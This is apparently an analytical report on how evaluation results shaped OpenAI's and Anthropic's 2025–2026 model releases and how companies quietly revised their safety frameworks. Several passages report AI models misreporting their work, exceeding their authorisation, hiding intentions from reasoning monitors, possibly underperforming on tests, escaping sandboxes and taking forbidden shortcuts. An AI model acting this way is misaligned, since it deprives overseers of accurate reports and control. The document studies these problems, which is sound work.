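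OpenAI published no indicative score for Critical in cybersecurity, and the evidence left room for a lower rating. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results and called Astra a very strong High, but it chose the more cautious reading. It had some reason to avoid the Critical rating, but it also had a commercial reason to accept it. The rating advertises the model's skill, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue. Readers would need the Capabilities Report, the failed laboratory attempts and any cut-off that staff wrote down before testing to judge how far the scores decided the rating.

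### How the rating changed Astra's release

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers could use Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities, and vetted defenders could apply for an intermediate level of access called Daybreak Blue.

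These levels greatly affected what people could do with the same model. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a sample attack with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. On a broader set of advanced requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, also after the Hugging Face incident, but rated them High in cybersecurity. It gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors because, it said, the ratings were the same. Astra received additional safeguards, including a system that reads the model's reasoning and actions during customers' work and can stop a task. All three releases followed the incident, so it alone can't explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly. For the two cheaper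 models, the rating nearly determined the safeguards.

There is much less sign that the Critical rating put Astra's release itself in doubt. On 10 August, three weeks before the designation, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model. Version 2 also allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if it has sufficient safeguards. According to OpenAI, the internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and its leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The White House also reviewed Astra under a voluntary process. Sam Altman said officials had asked for no changes to the safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

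Some of the evidence that the safeguards were sufficient was strong. Before classifiers were applied, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms, with more access than ordinary users, found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious safeguard failure. OpenAI found some new ones in its own searches and says it addressed them.

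The evidence about Astra's own conduct is harder to assess. OpenAI recreated the Hugging Face situation by giving models very difficult hacking tasks alongside a forbidden shortcut. Astra never tried to take the shortcut. OpenAI put the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried it at 56% on 1 September and at 48% on its launch page two days later, and an updated test later that month produced 59.6%. All three figures are far above Astra's zero. But in simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.8% of cases, against 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

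The capability result limited when, how and to whom OpenAI could release Astra. OpenAI probably made the decision to release it on other grounds and used the safeguards evidence to justify it. Comparing the launch plan from just before 6 August with the plan a week later would test this reading. So would evidence that the advisory group considered keeping Astra inside the company, or that an objection delayed the launch until staff had fixed something.

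### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. The reason was unrelated to any capability threshold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but Jain said a model that gives up less easily when it meets an obstacle may also be more inclined to go beyond its instructions.

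This is the clearest case in which test results seem to have changed whether OpenAI released a model, but the results were about alignment and did not come from dangerous-capability evaluations. Jain gave no scores in the statement and did not say where the bar was, so it's unclear whether managers followed a rule written beforehand or used their own judgement about a disappointing model.

Other considerations may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to withhold the update. The announcement came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed two US government agencies' websites, and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it probably lost less by withholding an update than it would have by withholding Astra itself. These circumstances would have made the decision easier, but the stated reason could still be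 true.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with higher dangerous-capability ratings than any model it had released before. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary quotes the ratings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026): Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and, for the first time in a released model, High in AI self-improvement. Ten weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments and was rated below High in self-improvement. OpenAI did not publish the value of the threshold for that rating.

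The new rating did little to hinder a release, because version 2 requires stronger security at that rating but no safeguards against misuse. OpenAI said it had expanded its monitoring and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. It also planned to limit the model version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a smaller group of approved users. These steps narrowed the terms of the release, as they had with GPT-6 Astra.

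OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its conduct, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had higher capability ratings. It is hard to tell how much the conduct had improved. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That seems similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant to some attempts to get around its refusals, and adjusted the refusals in response. In some tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at hiding its intentions from monitors that read its reasoning.

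OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and did worse on them, deliberately or not. The model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, but the two sets of tests may also have measured different skills. OpenAI kept the biology rating at High. If the model scored below its true ability, OpenAI may have relied on those scores to rule out Critical when they could not support that conclusion.

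The most useful internal record would be a table of the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same version of the alignment tests, with the standard OpenAI applied to each model and the date it set that standard. If GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, the results decided both releases. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have met the standard used in November, OpenAI had changed its standard, and whatever led to that change would explain the second release.

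## Whether results decided Anthropic's releases

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published its test scores and some of the cut-offs, so readers can compare scores with cut-offs more directly than they can for most of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards and security into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2023 the company had pledged not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could contain them. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* called Opus 4 the first real test of that policy.

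### Claude Opus 4 and the planning trial

Anthropic's tests included an uplift study. None of the six other developers covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) had run one by July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of steps.

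The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time, scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of the control group's score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had indicated that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

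Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to the limit to rule out the ASL-3 threshold. The trial's small size supports that caution. If the margins Anthropic reported (13 percentage points for both groups) are standard deviations, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the multiple runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. The multiple depends equally on the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the multiple for the same Opus 4 plans would have been 2.9.

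The trial could not have shown a significant risk by either of Anthropic's measures. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, which is below the upper cut-off. Anthropic also counted a gain of 80 percentage points as significant, but the largest possible gain was 75. The result could therefore only reassure Anthropic or leave it in doubt. Every participant also made critical errors, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that someone was 63% of the way to a weapon.

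Anthropic's other published cut-offs do not separate the two models clearly either.

| Test | Result that would support ruling out ASL-3 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Multiple of 2.8 or less | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Below the expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
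| Anthropic's finding | | Below the threshold | Not ruled out |

Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were on the same side of every cut-off in the table, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 protections. Opus 4 did pass a separate 80% mark on the first virology task, which Anthropic counted as evidence that a model had reached the threshold. Deloitte's specialists also thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, and saw smaller gains from Sonnet 4. These are reasonable grounds for treating the models differently, but people had to judge how much they mattered. The comparison may also understate Sonnet 4's risk, because its group in the planning trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable.

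The research institute Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk...*, questioned whether the tests supported the ASL-3 decision, which Anthropic described as "precautionary and provisional". It found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology. The image questions had the same problem, as even Anthropic's previous model scored above the experts.

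The results limited how Anthropic could release Opus 4, but only because Anthropic chose to treat doubt as a reason for stronger safeguards. As with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, how much the results influenced the decision depends on the order of events. If Anthropic's launch plan already included ASL-3 protections before the trial, the score mainly confirmed an existing decision. The score had much more influence if staff had planned to launch under ASL-2 and had to delay.

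### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer use some of its tests to rule out that a model had reached AI R&D-4, its next threshold for automated research. A model would reach that threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. The company had set benchmark scores below which it could rule the threshold out without much argument, and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The benchmarks consist of fairly short tasks, while a researcher has to work coherently for weeks, so these scores didn't show that the model could replace a researcher.

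According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on two other sources: impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the harnesses likely to exist soon. Specialist teams wrote up the findings, and another internal team criticised them. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy then concluded that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4 and below the next weapons threshold, and released it under ASL-3.

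METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey questions, the most serious being the choice of answers. Staff had to estimate the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen that answer, so such responses can't support a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

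Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have caught anyone who had misread the question and answered too low. One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold, and METR (2026) objected to Anthropic counting this missing answer as a "no".

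The wording may also have pushed answers down. The survey's title named the level Anthropic hoped to rule out, and a heading over the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that people can judge such questions well, because its own experiments had found developers to be poor judges of how much AI affects their work. Surveying more staff would not remove a bias they share.

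METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. The second kind of evidence did not exist in February, so Anthropic could not have used it to justify the release.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also thought Anthropic had been right to release the model under ASL-3, but he complained that the process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on to get the right answer for Opus 5. He thought the UK AI Security Institute's three working days with an early version were enough only for limited automated tests. Anthropic does not appear to have answered him directly, but it had already conceded in the system card that confidently ruling out the thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult". To address this,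 it would write a sabotage risk report, to the standard required at AI R&D-4, for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It could then meet that requirement without having to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The report for Opus 4.6 came out shortly after the launch.

Test results did little to decide the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had treated an inconclusive result as a reason for stronger protections with Opus 4, but when the benchmarks no longer supported a reassuring finding for Opus 4.6, it used staff opinion to reach one. The difference would be easier to defend if Anthropic had recorded in advance how many of the 16 staff would have to disagree for it to change its finding. Each person's original answer, given as a percentage, would also show whether the five were far from their colleagues or just on the other side of 50%.

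### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic went beyond adding safeguards and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic justified the restriction with hacking results. In one test using known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181, according to The Decoder. In another, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of one. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The AI Security Institute's tests that month were consistent with these results.

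Anthropic does not appear to have said that its policy required it to restrict Mythos Preview. In its formal finding on Opus 4.6 two months earlier, it named thresholds for automated research and for weapons, but none for hacking. Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because it wanted to develop new safeguards first, on an Opus model that posed less risk, and then release Mythos-class models widely.

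Anthropic largely followed that plan. Its *System Card* (2026) of 9 June covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a single model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable, which blocked certain requests about hacking and biology, while Mythos went to approved users. Three days later, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend access to both, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, so the company's own tests were not the only limit on access. Anthropic kept the two forms for later versions, as its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains.

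The hacking results are the best explanation for the restriction. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 widely in February, and the biggest change by April was how often its newest model could turn a flaw into an attack. The publicity was valuable, and because the model's price was high ($125 per million tokens of output, about three times what Fable 5.2 would cost in November), Anthropic may have lost fewer customers than it would have by withholding a cheap model. Without a threshold for hacking, nobody outside the company can tell how strong the results had to be, or whether 100 working attacks on Firefox, or 20, would have led to the same decision. Notes from the discussions in March and April would help, particularly if they record whether Anthropic would have released the model at once had its new safeguards been ready.

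### Judging one model by another

In July Anthropic assessed a new model by comparing it with one it had already released. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general sale and had been judged by Anthropic to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 also showed no new worrying tendencies. Comparing models this way means a company doesn't have to rebuild its whole argument for each one, and it makes sense if the first judgement was sound.

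Any mistake in the first judgement also carries over into the comparison. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk. An "overall" comparison can also hide a model's strength in one dangerous area. A model that scores 5 points lower than another on nine tests and 20 points higher on a tenth has a lower average, but the tenth test might cover viruses.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model had reached one chemical and biological threshold but not the next. Reaching the first threshold meant that the model needed protections against misuse, but whether those protections were adequate required a separate argument. Concluding that the model had not reached the next threshold required ruling out an ability, which raised the same difficulties as before.

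### Has research doubled in speed?

By August, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research by the pace of progress instead of by a hypothetical employee. It would reach the threshold when AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors) explains that the company planned, by that point, to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happened in its own AI development. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the threshold.

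The Opus 5.5 system card also found no sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card gave the speed-up as at least 1.5 times, which by itself does not rule out a speed-up of 2.

METR had meanwhile spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, at the company's invitation, and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra,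 who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already passed the threshold in that policy.

Anthropic's and METR's figures can both be right. The pace of progress may have risen between August and October, and 1.5 is the lower end of METR's interval for the benchmark index. The index also measures performance on tasks with clear answers, while the threshold concerns progress in general. The evidence leaves Anthropic roughly where it was with Opus 4 in 2025, near a threshold and unable to say confidently whether it has crossed it. If Anthropic treated the uncertainty as it did then, it would act as though it had crossed the threshold. That would not necessarily stop a release, because the protections it planned for that case concern theft and what happens inside the company.

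Staff opinion also played a part here, and the answers look very different from February's. In informal polls and interviews, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. They had reported about half that with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found such reports difficult to interpret.

A 12-fold gain for staff and a two-fold gain in progress could both be right. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction *f* of research time 12 times, and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12), which is 2 if *f* is 55%. But staff may also be exaggerating, or counting tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a related objection to an earlier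 figure for Mythos Preview. If AI help were worth four times the staff hours, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI systems and have every employee do four hours of work in each hour, which the essay considers very unlikely.

A survey is therefore weak evidence for either conclusion until it is checked against what the staff produce. Anthropic could pick comparable research tasks, assign them at random to people with and without its best model, and record how long each takes. It could then ask those people to estimate the difference and compare their estimates with the recorded times to see how far to trust their answers in other surveys.

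### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's report, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. The AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design had tested the underlying model.

Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws. But on Anthropic's other tests of this ability, Mythos 5.2 performed about as well as Opus 5.5.

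Anthropic still widened access. It had recently expanded its vetting programmes for Mythos, and large business customers outside those programmes could use the model through a security product that scans their code. In Fable 5.2, Anthropic also blocked about 55% fewer requests. Mythos Preview, a weaker model, had gone to only about 50 organisations in April. Capability alone cannot explain why the weaker model had narrower access, so Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards and vetting must have mattered at least as much. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests got past each version to check this, since a large drop in blocks could come from fewer false alarms or from more misses.

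Anthropic's evidence about the model's conduct has a similar gap. It placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to be sealed off from other systems) and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 recognised nine in ten scenarios as tests and never escaped in those, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 31% in the scenarios it took to be real. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by reporting the rate only for scenarios in which the model showed no sign of suspicion, though a model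 may suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic also relied on reviews of the model's work inside the company and on research into the model's internal workings.

### Staff who doubt that new models can be released safely

On 24 November Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether some unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen unnamed people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* They said the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in tests. They also said some models had hidden how they reached their answers, or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says insiders disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed,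 while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

Axios' two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they had access to results that the public has not seen. The report is consistent with MacKenzie's finding that the engineers closest to a technology know its weaknesses best. But worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist, and readers don't know how many of the sources worked at each company, what they had tested, or what share of their colleagues agreed. In Anthropic's February survey, staff gave their answers to their employer, which followed up with those whose answers were alarming. Axios' sources could speak without that pressure, but they selected themselves. An anonymous survey of all technical staff before a launch, in which they could give any percentage, would avoid both the pressure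 and the self-selection.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic told Axios that it had withheld a particular model because of its staff's doubts. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so that it could strengthen security.

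METR identified three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, all better than any the public had seen. Anthropic had said in August that it did not plan to release the first of them, Model 2. But staff were using the internal models for research, and METR linked them to the faster progress it had measured. Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it but does not address the risks of automated research. An unreleased model can also do harm outside the company that built it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. To learn whether test results limited the use of these models at all, outsiders would need to know which internal uses Anthropic refused, and after which tests.

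## Whether the published rules stay fixed

A test result affects a release only through a company's rules, and companies change those rules. Meta's 2025 framework prescribed "Do not release" for a "high" risk rating. In April 2026 Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations", as Zhu records. A model whose rating would have blocked its release in March could therefore have been released in May, if safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. A company can also move a threshold so that a score that used to cross it no longer does. Someone who reads only the current rules won't learn about earlier, stricter commitments.

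### Counting the changes companies don't announce

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks, and whatever each company published about its revisions. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments. He counted as a commitment any statement that the company will do something, whether it says "must" or only "may".

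Zhu calls a change material if it alters any of six things: the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strong the obligation is, how much the company discloses, or the consequence. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, and so is deleting an item from a list that begins with "including". Rewording a sentence at the same strength is not material, nor is deleting an item from a list of examples.

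He then asked whether a reader who saw only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change. Meta announced its new response to a high rating in its change log. Google DeepMind partially announced a change to its threshold for automated research. It replaced an example of what would count, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, with a reference to historical rates that gives no figure, and told readers only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In 2025, OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" without announcing it. The new version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentioned this.

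If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number of silent ones and *P* the number that the company partially announced, the silent revision rate has two forms:

- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Companies published an account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four were all from xAI, which published no account. The eight pairs with accounts contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were unannounced and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is therefore 64% (95% interval 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate, which counts only the unannounced changes, is 30% (26% to 35%).

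Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the binding text. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Longer explanations did not reliably help. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite is more than 14,000 words long, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by the strict standard. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, worked better. When Anthropic revised its policy again that April, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two silent. Even with a redline, readers have to work out for themselves which edits matter and whether they loosen a rule.

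Companies also replaced nine files without changing their version numbers. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models its framework covered. The framework apparently no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

### How reliable the figures are

Zhu designed the coding rules, used Anthropic's Claude for the first pass and settled the disputed cases. Nobody else checked the coding by hand. The reliability checks used Claude models, which may share the same blind spots, and Anthropic's own policies were among the documents. The coding from two of these models matched Zhu's only moderately on whether companies had announced a change. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The overall results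 were closer, with strict rates of 52% and 55% on a sample where Zhu's was 58%.

The lenient rate is the least stable figure. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mostly because he reclassified silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

The 75% figure also leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Neither figure shows that the frameworks became less protective overall, because a minor reporting duty counts as much as a promise not to release a model. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries, so it is unclear whether a strict rate of 64% is unusual.

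### Why weakenings might get less attention

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her 1996 book on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after take-off. In a large organisation, specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how all the small departures from the rules add up. Under this explanation, the people who write a safety framework's change log describe the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest, without needing to hide anything.

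John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often present outsiders with a formal structure that has little to do with their daily work. Such an organisation would publicise the safeguards it adds more than the promises it loosens.

Structural secrecy fits the large number of partial announcements. A company that reports making its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive", for example, describes the general change but not which promises changed. But structural secrecy doesn't explain why companies leave weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings. Zhu concludes that Meyer and Rowan's account fits this difference better.

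The data support that conclusion only weakly. By the lenient standard, the difference nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings silent against 30% of strengthenings. Companies mentioned the two about equally often but were vaguer about weakenings. The difference ran in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time if companies disclosed both kinds of change equally well. Several pairs had only two or four strengthenings.

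Zhu acknowledges that there is also an innocent explanation, which is that the people who write change logs may be proud of the new measures they worked on. Meyer and Rowan's theory is also about a gap between displayed rules and practice, while Zhu compared only documents. Internal drafts would be better evidence. Meyer and Rowan's theory would be favoured if staff had listed the weakenings and someone cut them before publication, but Vaughan's explanation would look stronger if the first draft omitted them too.

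### When a looser rule is a better one

Companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience of using them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that language models were essentially chat interfaces when the company wrote its original policy in September 2023, but can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Rules for the older systems were bound to miss some dangers and exaggerate others.

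After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed several ways it had fallen short. It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, so it extended the deadline to six months. The policy also required tests designed to show that a model was a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, but the tests in one area were not designed to show this. Anthropic replaced that requirement with informal estimates because its methods could not support confident predictions.

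Both lapses ended with a looser rule. Outsiders can struggle to tell a sensible correction from a company excusing itself, so it matters whether the company gives evidence that the old rule was bad. Anthropic did so for the deadline, saying the three-month schedule had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly. A six-month interval could produce better evidence about each model, but it also leaves more time in which a model could cross a threshold unnoticed.

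In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to try not to make its published safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This promise covers its plans for improving safeguards but not the capability thresholds.

### Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used two thresholds that the company had rewritten since its February report. Anthropic changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May and the one for automated research on 8 July.

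The weapons threshold had already changed in other ways. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, which would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, its existing standard. In the February 2026 rewrite, it promised at least ASL-3 protections for its chemical and biological thresholds, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Next Web compared the wording before and after May.

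| Date | What a model would have to do | What Anthropic would do itself |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons | Adopt safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | "Significantly help" threat actors develop novel weapons | Keep at least ASL-3 protections |
| Since May 2026 | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise in developing novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers |

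The difference between helping and substituting can be large. Suppose a well-funded team has a 2% chance of developing a new weapon without a leading specialist and a 40% chance with one. A model that raises the 2% to 20% has helped enormously but has not replaced the specialist.

In the August report, Anthropic said that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The first part of that finding seems to describe a model that had crossed the old threshold. Because Anthropic published both parts, readers can at least see how much the result depends on the threshold's wording.

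Anthropic gives one reason for the May revision in its change log, "to better track the threat model of concern". One argument for the revision is that nearly any capable model significantly helps a scientist with something, so the old wording might have covered models that added little to the danger. Anthropic describes scarce expertise as the main barrier to developing such weapons, and a model that removed that barrier would be far more dangerous than one that saved experts some time. But the change log includes no evidence that the old threshold had produced a false alarm. Anthropic also presumably knew a good deal about what Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 could do when the revision took effect, two weeks before it released them.

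Mowshowitz accepts that a model replacing scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that route to a weapon. A model might instead help a team that already has specialists work much faster or try many more designs.

The May revision probably affected releases less than the change in wording suggests, since Anthropic promised at least ASL-3 protections before and after it. The company made a bigger change in February, when it stopped promising safeguards beyond ASL-3 for the more dangerous threshold. It moved the stronger measures, including security good enough to resist well-resourced attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

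### Anthropic's new threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had more trouble defining when AI has doubled the speed of research. The February wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. That threshold is harder to reach if extra effort brings diminishing returns. For example, if progress grows with the square root of research effort, effort has to quadruple before progress doubles.

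The July revision dealt with a different problem. Suppose an index of AI capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year, but would now rise by only 5 without AI tools because the easy improvements have run out. If AI keeps the pace at 10, it has doubled what progress would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, because progress at a steady pace might simply continue. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

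Anthropic explained this change much more fully than the one for weapons, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation is persuasive if the worry is runaway acceleration, but less so if it is dependence on AI, since AI accounts for half of all progress in the example even though the total amount of progress is unchanged. METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before still matters under the revised threshold, because METR compared recent progress with the earlier pace. But the threshold now requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, which may be a higher bar than METR's.

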